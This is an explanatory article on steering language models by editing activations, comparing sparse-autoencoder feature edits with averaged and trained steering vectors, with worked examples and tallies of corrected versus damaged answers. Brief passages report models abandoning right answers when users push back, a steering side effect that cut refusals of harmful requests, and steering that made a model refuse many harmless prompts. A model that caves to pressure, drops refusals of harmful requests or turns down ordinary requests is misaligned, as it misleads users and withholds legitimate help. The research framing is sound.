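# Correcting specific language-model failures by steering: targeted features versus optimised steering vectors

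## What is steering, and how does a targeted correction differ from a global one?

Steering changes a language model's output by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs. A language model is a network with billions of parameters, called weights, which stay fixed once training ends. When text goes in, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses the last of these to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input text, and steering changes the activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering should be recognised alongside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting a model, partly because a developer can switch it off at any moment.

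Much of the early work on steering tried to change a model's manner, such as its tone, sentiment or willingness to refuse a request. It is harder to correct a recurring mistake without retraining the model or introducing new mistakes. Researchers have tried this in two ways. Targeted feature steering edits a small set of internal components that researchers have linked to one kind of mistake. Global steering adds a single vector, built for a whole task or behaviour, on every input.

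### The residual stream and its directions

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps one running vector. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. Each layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

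Because each layer adds its output to a running sum that later layers read, a researcher can intervene by adding another vector to that sum. If the vector is added after layer 13, for example, every layer from 14 onwards works from the altered sum. Whether this has a useful effect depends on how the later layers respond to that particular vector. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many recognisable properties (sentiment, truthfulness, the language of a text) correspond to directions in activation space, the space of all possible activation vectors. Under this hypothesis, the further an activation lies along a direction, the more strongly the corresponding property is present.

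Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some properties behave approximately like this, from a strong version, in which nearly all do. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. Steering can work under the weak version, but only if the property being steered is one of those that behave this way, and nothing guarantees that "this answer leaves something out" is one of them. Also, when two directions are not at right angles, pushing an activation along one also moves it along the other. Braun cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

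### Vectors, probes and features

Write h for the activation at some layer and position. A steering vector v is a fixed vector that changes it to

h′ = h + αv

where α, the steering strength, scales the push. The right size is a matter of trial. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, used a strength of 1.5 on a Llama model, a push about 17% as long as the residual-stream vector itself. Too weak a push changes nothing. Too strong a push degrades the text, possibly, Braun suggests, because it moves the activation into regions that the later layers never met in training. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, dealt with this by choosing α separately for each vector, at the point where the model's prediction error on text had risen by a set amount.

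The simplest choice for v is the difference-in-means vector, which is the average activation over one set of examples minus the average over a contrasting set. In one of Braun's examples, about impatience, the prompt offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun runs it twice, once with the impatient answer already filled in and once with the patient one, and records the layer-13 activation at the answer both times. The steering vector is the average difference over 250 such pairs. Subtracting removes what the two sets share and leaves whatever consistently differs between them, which can include differences the researcher never meant to capture.

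An optimised steering vector is instead trained by gradient descent, the same step-by-step procedure that trains the model's weights. Gradient descent adjusts the entries of v until a chosen loss on the model's outputs is low.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Liu's probe, for example, separated one kind of error on medical exam questions from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. A probe doesn't change the model, but it can be used to detect when to steer.

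The last tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Models appear to represent more concepts than an activation has entries, so inspecting the entries one by one reveals little. An SAE rewrites the activation in a much larger vocabulary. Its encoder computes a value for each of many thousands of features, and a sparsity rule sets almost all of those values to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activation as a weighted sum:

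h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Here zⱼ is the activation value of feature j, fⱼ is that feature's direction, and b is a constant. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for the Qwen family of open models, the dictionary for Qwen3-8B has about 64,000 features, while the activation has 4,096 entries. Only the 50 or 100 features with the largest values are active at any one position.

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and uses no labels. Researchers (or another language model) label the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is active. These labels describe when a feature is active, which does not always match its effect on the model's output. Chalnev and colleagues found a feature in the small model Gemma-2-2B that is active on the names of months, but steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years. The feature turned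 out to be active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year usually comes next.

### What counts as a failure mode

A failure mode is a recurring kind of error that someone can define and count separately from other errors, so "the model is bad at medicine" is too broad to be one.

*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies models that write chest X-ray reports from images. A report can omit a finding, invent one, put it in the wrong place or misjudge its severity, and an automatic scorer counts each type of error by comparing the report with a reference report. Separate counts matter because reducing one type of error can increase another. A model that mentions fewer findings will invent fewer but omit more.

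Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, sometimes fail in a different way, by getting stuck repeating the same passage. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. When the models always chose their most probable next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics problems, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. A program can detect a loop from the text alone, but detecting an omitted finding requires a reference, which doesn't exist for a new patient.

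*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) uses an even narrower definition. It studies models that must decide whether to call an external tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline, and defines each failure by an ordered pair of the right action and the action the model took. Calling a tool when the model should have declined is one failure mode, and declining when it should have called a tool would be another.

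### Three choices that often run together

"Targeted" and "global" sound like two settings of one switch. In practice a researcher makes three separate decisions.

Steering methods differ in where the direction comes from. In Ostermann and colleagues' classification, some methods take differences between averages, some train the intervention, and some draw on a feature dictionary.

Steering methods also differ in how narrow their goal is, and the source of the direction does not determine this. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which studies conflicts among time-dependent facts that a model has stored, uses the same averaging method to compute one direction from all the verified cases, one per broad domain such as politics or sports, or one per relation in the fact database. Narrower directions have fewer training cases to draw on, so a relation or domain with fewer than 10 uses the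 shared direction instead. Trained vectors can be narrow too. Braun describes 2022 work by Subramani and colleagues that used gradient descent to find vectors that made a model produce one particular target sentence.

The remaining decision is when to intervene. Global steering acts on every input, while gated steering acts only on inputs that a detector selects. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tests both with a single difference-in-means direction in conversations where the user challenges the model's answer. The direction separates cases where the model kept a right answer from cases where it abandoned one. The experimenters first added it after every challenge, then only where the detector predicted that the model's first answer had been right.

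Targeted feature steering typically combines a direction from a dictionary with a narrow goal, while global steering typically combines a direction found by averaging or training with a broad goal and no gate. If one outperforms the other in an experiment, the cause could be how the direction was found, how broad the goal was, or whether a gate was used.

The bundles also have more in common mechanically than their names suggest, because editing a feature adds a vector as well. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues encode the activation, change a few feature values, decode both the edited and the unedited version, and add the difference to the original activation at a chosen strength. The decoder is a weighted sum, so every feature they left alone cancels, and the difference comes to

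δ = the sum, over the edited features j, of (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)fⱼ

Switching feature j off therefore adds −zⱼfⱼ, scaled by the strength. A feature edit can only combine a handful of directions already in the dictionary, and its size depends on the input. Where the feature is already inactive, switching it off adds nothing, which acts as a crude gate. An optimised steering vector is instead found by minimising a loss. It can point anywhere in a space of several thousand dimensions, and it is the same on every input.

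Even that difference can disappear, because the basic formula in *Qwen-Scope* adds a feature's direction at a strength the user sets, which produces an ordinary steering vector taken from a feature dictionary. In the paper's example, a model answering in English slipped into Chinese, and suppressing one Chinese-language feature removed the stray text. This single example doesn't establish an error rate.

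### Counting corrections and damage

A correction is a wrong answer that steering makes right, and damage is a right answer that steering makes wrong. Suppose a share e of the model's answers is wrong to begin with. Steering corrects a share c of those and damages a share d of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

ec − (1 − e)d

Suppose a model answers 300 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and steering has a correction rate c of 20% and a damage rate d of 10%. The correction rate is twice the damage rate, which seems favourable.

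| | Right after steering | Wrong after steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before steering | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong before steering | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Steering corrects 60 wrong answers but makes 70 right answers wrong, so accuracy drops from 70% to 69%. This happens because the model had more right answers than wrong ones before steering.

An intervention breaks even when the correction rate c divided by the damage rate d equals (1 − e) / e, where e is the share of answers that were wrong before the intervention. If 30% of answers are wrong, a correction rate of 20% offsets a damage rate of about 8.6%. If only 5% are wrong, it offsets a damage rate of about 1%. The more accurate the model already is, the less damage an intervention can do before it lowers overall accuracy. Narrow goals make this harder, because eliminating a failure that accounts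 for 3% of answers gains at most 3 points, while an ungated intervention puts every right answer at risk.

Steering can produce a net gain or a net loss. When Liu removed from the residual stream a direction linked to one kind of medical reasoning error, 131 of 1,273 answers went from wrong to right and 177 went from right to wrong, a loss of 3.6 points. Li and Li used a separate vector for each failure mode and a detector to switch it on, which corrected 92 decisions and damaged 13 on Qwen2.5-7B. Corrections and damage can also be counted for methods that don't involve activations. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tracks recovery and regression as a model critiques and revises its own solutions. When Liu prompted a model to check its own work, it corrected 133 answers and damaged 208.

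When there are more than two options, a model can abandon a wrong answer without reaching the right one, so c counts only the errors that become correct answers. On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li's intervention moved the model off its mistaken action in 59.8% of the errors they targeted but brought it to the correct action in only 43.7%, so c is 43.7%.

The choice of denominator for d can hide how often steering breaks the right decisions it is applied to. One of their interventions, on the model Phi-3.5-mini, produced a net gain of 55 decisions but broke 52 of the 93 right decisions on which the detector fired. The damage looks modest as a share of all the right decisions, because most of them were never steered.

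The formula can also give zero when behaviour has changed a lot. In *Room to Reconsider*, the always-on vector at a strength of 8 cut caving in Qwen3-4B from 6.1% to 0%. It also cut the rate at which the model fixed its own wrong answers after a challenge from 13.8% to 1.5%, while accuracy did not change. The loss of self-correction is a side effect, meaning any change in behaviour other than the intended one. The formula leaves out other side effects, such as clumsier prose or more refusals, so researchers have to measure them separately.

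## How are the features behind a failure found and edited?

An SAE supplies thousands of features but doesn't show which ones contribute to a particular mistake. To find and edit them, a researcher labels examples of the error, records the model's activations on them, shortlists features, intervenes on those features to test which ones affect the error, and then changes their values while the model runs. The labelling and recording steps limit what the later steps can find.

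One failure in Li and Li's study is calling an external tool when the model should have declined. To find the features behind it, a researcher compares requests on which the model made this mistake with requests on which it didn't. If the second set includes every request the model handled correctly, the top features may only mark requests that mention something a tool could do. Limiting the second set to requests the model rightly declined removes that difference, because declining was then the right action in both sets.

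The activations used to find features can come from the prompt or from the answer. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, argue for using the answer, because steering aims to change what the model writes, and features active while it reads a question mostly reflect the question. When they adapted three rival methods to use activations from generated tokens, all three improved.

### Ranking features by their activations

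The simplest score for a feature is the difference between its average values on the two sets. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tests this score and three others. The first counts how often a feature is active instead of how strongly, and the second requires a difference in both. The third uses mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value reveals about the model's behaviour. With each score, the researcher ranks the features and keeps the top k.

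Cho and colleagues use correlation with success. They mark each answer as right or wrong and compute, for feature i,

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) · Var(y))

where zᵢ is the feature's activation value and y is the mark. When the mark is simply right or wrong, this is the difference in averages again, divided by how much the feature's value varies from answer to answer (and multiplied by a constant that is the same for every feature). Correlation therefore favours a feature with a small, consistent difference over one with large, erratic values.

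Both scores take little compute, since one pass over the data ranks every feature at once, but a high score can be due to chance. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 features in each of 26 layers, or more than 400,000 candidates. With only 100 labelled answers, several unrelated features can reach a correlation of 0.4 by luck. Cho and colleagues put the minimum workable sample at 100 answers but found that results became stable only at about 4,000. That many labelled examples may not be available for a rare failure.

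### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature can reliably separate right answers from wrong ones and still be useless for steering. An SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the detective part and the decoder as the generative part. Training links them only by requiring the decoder's direction to help rebuild the activation wherever the feature is active. That activation contains both the word the model has just read and the model's preparations for the next one, so a feature that detects a concept may push the output towards whatever usually follows it. For example, the direction of the month feature in Chalnev and colleagues' study produced years. They also found a feature that is active on "say" and whose direction raises another feature that is active on "hello".

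Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure the two roles separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They begin with the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token predictions. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction most favours.

To compute a feature's input score, Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and note the token in each where its value peaks. The score is the share of those tokens that appear in this list of 20.

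The output score comes from an intervention. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's value by a large amount. They then find whichever of the 20 listed tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of |V| tokens and probability p, they compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

and the output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. A score near 1 means that raising the feature makes the model almost certain to produce one of the feature's own tokens.

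Few of the 100 features chosen at random from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and features in between scored low on both. A layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A layer 22 feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

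Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of all features and raised the average number of target tokens in a 20-token continuation from 0.5–0.6 to about 1. The filter also brought SAE steering much closer to supervised methods on AxBench, a benchmark of steering towards named concepts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a similar gap between how readable SAE features are and how useful they are for steering, across several model sizes and SAE designs.

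The output score is good for discarding features that do nothing. It is less useful for finding the cause of an error, because it measures whether a feature promotes its own vocabulary. A feature that makes a model skip a step of an argument may have no vocabulary of its own, unlike a feature for hair.

### Switching features off one at a time

The direct test is to change a feature and count the errors again. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this with 500 prefiltered features in a model that writes chest X-ray reports, switching each one off and recording the change in every type of error:

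Δ = errors with the feature off − errors with it on

A feature with a negative Δ was contributing to the error and is a candidate for suppression, while one with a positive Δ was reducing the error and is a candidate for boosting. Each type of error needed its own list of features, because those whose removal most reduced invented findings were different from those whose removal most increased omissions.

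Ablation is the only one of the four selection methods that measures the failure itself under intervention, but it takes by far the most compute. The output score needs one short run per feature and no examples of the error. Ablation requires rerunning the model on the whole test set for each feature and grading every answer, so researchers usually start with a score that takes less compute. The most extreme of 500 noisy estimates will usually overstate the true effect, so the chosen features need a second test on fresh examples.

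Ablating features one at a time can also miss those that back each other up. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a Qwen model's feature that is active on text about the philosophy of mind. Strongly suppressing this feature alone left the model's output intact on every prompt, but suppressing it together with a set of other features nearly orthogonal to it made the output collapse.

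### Why a longer list can stop helping

If editing a single feature does little, more features can be edited at once. Liu and colleagues varied the number edited from 100 to 1,500 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, on tasks that included making text more positive and less toxic. As the number increased, success generally rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. It did not improve steadily under any of the four methods used to rank features.

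They also tested whether the top-ranked features were the best set of a given size. With k fixed at 100, they kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of the 32 sets drawn this way did better than the original top 100. A few such results are unsurprising in 32 draws, and nobody could have identified the better sets in advance. Still, the result suggests that the exact ranking carries little information beyond the first few dozen features.

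One reason is that features far down the list have little effect or push the wrong way, and if enough of them are included, they outweigh the good ones. Another is feature splitting. An SAE often divides one concept among several similar features, each covering some of the contexts. These features can have very different activation scores even when their directions do much the same thing, so one may rank highly while another falls far below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues address this by combining a high-ranked feature with the features whose directions are closest to it, weighting each neighbour by its similarity. In most of their 24 comparisons, this raised success by less than two percentage points, and the largest gain was 4.5 points.

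Features can also interact inside the model. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated task. Hewitt trained them to do this, so the experiment shows that adding directions can fail badly, not that it usually does. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 16 features already allow 65,536 sets. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses 16 of the features published with *CorrSteer* and tests a random sample of 1,024 sets.

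### CorrSteer from start to finish

*CorrSteer* automates the whole procedure in three stages. The first ranks features by their correlation with success, using each feature's highest value over the generated tokens. Averaging over tokens worked badly on longer answers, because a feature active at only one or two positions has an average close to zero. The second stage sets each feature's steering strength to its average value over the correct answers. The third steers the model with the chosen features and checks whether its answers improve.

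The method has three variants. The smallest uses the one feature with the highest correlation in the whole model, and a larger one uses the best feature from each layer. The pruned variant starts from that larger set and keeps only the features that improve on the unsteered model in a validation test, so the third stage changes the selection only in this variant. On Llama-3.1-8B, pruning kept 24 of 31 features for one benchmark and only 5 of 31 for another.

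While the model generates an answer, each chosen feature i adds cᵢfᵢ to the residual stream in its own layer, where cᵢ is its strength and fᵢ is its direction. So each selected layer has its own fixed vector, which is added at every generated token whatever the question. The SAE is no longer needed at this stage. *CorrSteer* takes its directions from a dictionary but has a broad goal and no gate. Wrong answers on a multiple-choice test also come from many different failure modes.

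Cho and colleagues measured damage with a side effect ratio, which is the number of answers that went from right to wrong divided by the number that changed in either direction. At a ratio of 0.5, steering damages as many answers as it corrects. In the previous section's example, where steering corrected 60 answers and damaged 70, the ratio would be 70/130, or 0.54. The results below are averages over repeated runs on Gemma-2-2B.

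| Benchmark | Unsteered accuracy (%) | Best feature per layer (%) | Pruned set (%) | Side effect ratio, per layer | Side effect ratio, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, more options) | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| BBQ, ambiguous (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| BBQ, unambiguous | 75.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
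| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 54.4 | 40.3 | 53.1 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| XSTest (avoiding needless refusals) | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The gains are largest where one general tendency helps on most questions, such as refusing more often. They are close to zero on SimpleQA, which requires facts that the model either has or lacks. Every variant lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which requires several steps of working. Cho and colleagues attribute this to different steps needing different steering, which a fixed vector can't provide.

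Some of the MMLU gain may come from better formatting, because a small model can lose marks by failing to answer with one of the permitted letters. In one run, steering raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%. Forcing the unsteered model to choose among the four letters gave 55.4%, so fixing the format alone could produce about three quarters of the gain. Cho and colleagues answer that steering kept 89% of its average gain after they removed every feature labelled as punctuation or formatting. This is evidence against the format explanation, but it isn't decisive, since a feature labelled "medical" could still push the model towards answering with a letter.

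The controls used by Cho and colleagues are open to a similar doubt. Accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.3% with randomly chosen features and 6.2% with shuffled right-and-wrong marks. They call this close to chance, but guessing among four options would give 25%. Scores near 6% suggest that the model had stopped producing valid answers. The controls do show that steering with arbitrary features at these strengths severely damages the model's performance.

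The side effect ratio doesn't measure how many answers change. On MMLU, the best-feature-per-layer variant corrected 697 answers and damaged 182, while fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and damaged 1,108. The net gains are almost equal, but fine-tuning damaged six times as many answers, while its ratio was only about twice as high (0.41 compared with 0.21). The ratio also covers only the benchmark in use. On HarmBench, it counts additional refusals as corrections and leaves out refusals of harmless requests. In a separate test at different strengths, full-strength steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60% and refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 2.4% to 21.9%. Cho and colleagues describe the safety gain as targeted, but in that test the refusal rate rose more on safe prompts than on harmful ones.

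*CorrSteer* only adds features that correlate with success. When Cho and colleagues instead subtracted features that correlate with failure, one in each layer, accuracy on the unambiguous BBQ questions fell from 75% to 12%. They conclude that steering should amplify good features and leave bad ones alone. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion about subtracting a fixed amount at every generated token, which alters the model's activations even where the feature is inactive. Switching the feature off would change nothing at those tokens.

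### Writing the edit back

Switching a feature off requires running the SAE alongside the model. After changing the feature values from z to z′, the researcher can put the result back into the model in two ways.

Arad and colleagues replace the activation h with decode(z′), where z′ is the edited version of the SAE's feature values z. An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so h = decode(z) + ε, where ε is the part the reconstruction misses. Any such replacement deletes ε, even when z′ equals z, and ε can contain information that later layers use.

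Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' additive edit, described earlier, avoids this:

h′ = h + α(decode(z′) − decode(z))

The bracket contains only the consequences of the edit, so ε stays in place. With no edit, the bracket is zero and the model runs normally.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let feature 1 have direction (1, 0) and value 2, and let feature 2 have direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 1.5. With no constant term, the reconstruction is

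2 · (1, 0) + 1.5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 1.2)

Suppose the real activation is (3.1, 1.0) and the SAE reconstructs it as (2.9, 1.2), which leaves out (0.2, −0.2). Switching feature 1 off adds (−2, 0) and doubling feature 2 adds (0.9, 1.2), for a total change of (−1.1, 1.2). At α = 1, adding this change to the real activation gives (2.0, 2.2). Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction gives (1.8, 2.4) instead, because the reconstruction lacks the (0.2, −0.2).

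The example also shows a problem that neither method solves. The researcher removed 2 units along the first direction, but the activation moved by only 1.1 units that way, because the two directions overlap and boosting feature 2 put back 0.9. Any later layer that reads the first direction will still be affected by the large component that remains. To get the full drop of 2, the researcher would have to set feature 1 to −0.9, but the encoder never produces negative values.

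Overlap between features can also strengthen an edit. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that a feature whose direction is similar to many others needs a much smaller push to make a model refuse than an isolated feature does, because the push also acts along those similar directions. This helps when the neighbouring features serve the same behaviour, but otherwise the researcher has also edited features that were not on the shortlist.

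### Building a vector from its measured effects

All the methods so far choose features and then use their decoder directions. In SAE-Targeted Steering, Chalnev and colleagues instead first measure what many steering vectors do to the model's output, then construct a vector predicted to have the desired effect.

To measure one vector, they generate text with and without it and feed both sets of text back through the model. The SAE gives the average value of every feature in each set, and the difference is that vector's effect. They did this for 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE. They then fitted a linear map that predicts effects from vectors:

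ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, ŷ is the predicted change in each of 16,384 features, M is a matrix with one column for each feature, and b is the change that the map predicts whatever the vector. To raise feature j, they use

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

scaled to length 1. The column Mⱼ is the direction along which the predicted effect on feature j rises fastest. The second term pushes against the changes that steering brings about in general. When they steered with the month feature, for instance, the largest effect by far was on a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning.

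The formula does not keep the other features fixed. The first term leaves feature k unchanged only if column Mₖ is at right angles to Mⱼ, so the vector raises the chosen feature but may also change others. The map is also an approximation, because the model's response to a vector is not linear.

Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on nine topics and moods, such as weddings, London and anger. Another language model scored each text on whether it matched the target topic or mood and whether it made sense, and they multiplied the two scores. On Gemma-2-2B, their method beat both the decoder direction and a difference-in-means vector on seven of the nine. For London, the feature's decoder direction scored 0.006, while the vector built to raise that feature scored 0.54.

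*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends this from one feature to many. Its method, FGAA, subtracts the average SAE feature values on undesired examples from the average on desired ones. It then drops features that are active more than 1% of the time and features that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text. It keeps the largest positive and negative differences that remain, and passes this target through Chalnev and colleagues' map to get a steering vector. If the SAE has split a concept into several features, the target can include them together, so nobody has to pick one by hand.

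| Method | Average score, Gemma-2-2B | Average score, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of one feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 |

FGAA was best on eight of the nine goals on the smaller model but on only four on the larger one, where the difference-in-means vector was best on three. Soo and colleagues tuned the number of features that FGAA keeps, which may account for some of its lead. A more important limitation for correcting errors is that all nine goals are topics or moods. Making a model mention weddings doesn't show that a vector built the same way would stop it from omitting a diagnosis.

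### What a dictionary leaves out

Any method that works through SAE features depends on the SAE having useful features for the failure, and it may not. *Steering LLMs?* notes that a complete list of features isn't guaranteed. Chalnev and colleagues point out that niche concepts may appear only in extremely large SAEs, and that their method can't target a feature the SAE lacks. Whatever the SAE fails to capture is in ε, which the additive edit deliberately leaves unchanged, so no feature edit will change any part of the failure that lies there.

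A dictionary's features also depend on how it was trained. A larger dictionary may split a feature that a smaller one kept whole. Two training runs with the same dictionary size and data can also produce different features, because training starts from random numbers and more than one dictionary can give an accurate, sparse reconstruction. A correction built on feature 12,904 of one SAE therefore can't be transferred by number to another SAE, which may have no similar feature at all. A researcher who finds a promising feature should check whether a second SAE contains something similar, but few models have even one good set of SAEs. *CorrSteer*, for example, was limited to models covered by two public collections.

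### Steering with single neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap steer with the model's own neurons instead of a trained dictionary. Each neuron in a transformer layer computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Shone and Dunlap use these output vectors as ready-made steering vectors. They choose neurons based on the passages that activate them and what their vectors contribute to the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They report that the chosen neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Because neurons are part of the model, there is no reconstruction error, and everyone who downloads the model has the same ones.

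Researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that neurons seemed uninterpretable because researchers looked only at when they are active. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reaches a compatible conclusion for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Most of the neurons had either a single role or one dominant role, and written descriptions of them were enough to distinguish passages that activate them from random text with 95% accuracy.

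Choosing a neuron requires knowing both what activates it and how it affects the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. The automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't include the name.

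## How is one steering vector optimised for a whole task?

A researcher can build a steering vector for a whole task without a dictionary of features, either by averaging activations or by gradient descent. Vectors trained by gradient descent often steer more strongly than averaged ones, but they are harder to interpret.

### Contrastive activation addition

The standard averaging method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced. The researcher collects hundreds of multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the target behaviour and the other shows its opposite. As with Braun's impatience vector, the researcher fills in each option's letter in turn and averages the differences in activation. As Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, write it, the vector at a given layer is

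v = (1/|D|) Σ [A(p, c₊) − A(p, c₋)]

where D is the set of questions, p is a question, c₊ and c₋ are the two letters, and A is the activation at the letter.

CAA assumes that a model reading a filled-in answer is in the same state as a model about to behave that way. Cao and colleagues found cases where this assumption fails. In one question, the user has found buried gold and asks whether to keep it secretly (A) or tell the authorities (B). They filled in (A), added the wealth-seeking vector and let Llama-2-7b-chat continue. The model replied that it could not recommend claiming the gold and stressed honesty. The activation at "(A)" therefore came from a model that was about to object to (A), which made it a poor sample of wealth-seeking.

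CAA also assumes that the average difference is a good guide to individual pairs. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a physics paper that borrows the method, points out that a difference in means captures only the average response, so large responses in single pairs can cancel. If half the pairs differ by +5 along some direction and half by −5, the average is zero and the vector has no component along that direction, even though every pair differs along it. The paper compares the difference in means with Fisher's criterion, which looks for a direction that separates the two averages while keeping the spread within each set small. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) keeps the individual differences instead of averaging them. It pairs each positive activation with its nearest neighbour among the negative ones, trains an SAE on the differences, and steers with each resulting direction to find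 out what that direction does.

CAA works well for some behaviours and badly for others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which steering vectors were unreliable or had the opposite of the intended effect.

### One training step

Training replaces the filled-in letter with a direct measure of what the model outputs. The researcher picks a layer, freezes all the model's weights, and treats the entries of v as the only adjustable numbers. For a vector that should make answers correct, a natural loss is

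L(v) = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; h + v) + λ‖v‖²

Here xᵢ is one of N prompts, aᵢ is its correct answer, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in that answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to that answer when v is added to its activations h. The first term falls as the correct answers become more likely. The second term is the sum of the squared entries of v, weighted by λ.

Suppose v starts at zero. A training step runs the model on a small batch of prompts with their right answers, adding v at the chosen layer. At each position in an answer, the model receives the right tokens so far, rather than its own output, and assigns a probability to the right next token. The loss for that token falls as its probability rises, from 1.61 at a probability of 0.2 to 0.69 at 0.5.

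A backward pass then computes how the loss would change if each entry of v rose slightly. It runs through the frozen layers above v, because v affects the output through them. The optimiser moves each entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss, while the penalty pulls it slightly towards zero. The next step repeats this with a new batch.

Optimising a steering vector for Llama 2-7B-Chat adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of the model's about 7 billion parameters. It still takes far more compute than averaging activations, which needs only one run of the model per example and no backward pass.

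Without the penalty, v could keep growing as long as the training answers became slightly more likely. But the size of v is a crude measure of how much steering disturbs the model, since a short push in a sensitive direction can change the output more than a long push in an insensitive one. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) instead bases the penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far steering has moved the model's output probabilities. The penalty weights each direction by how much a small push along it changes the next-token probabilities. This approximation ignores how one changed token alters the rest of the response.

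A more basic weakness is that the loss scores the model on text somebody else wrote. In use, the model continues from its own words, including its mistakes, so a vector can reach a low loss without improving the answers the model gives.

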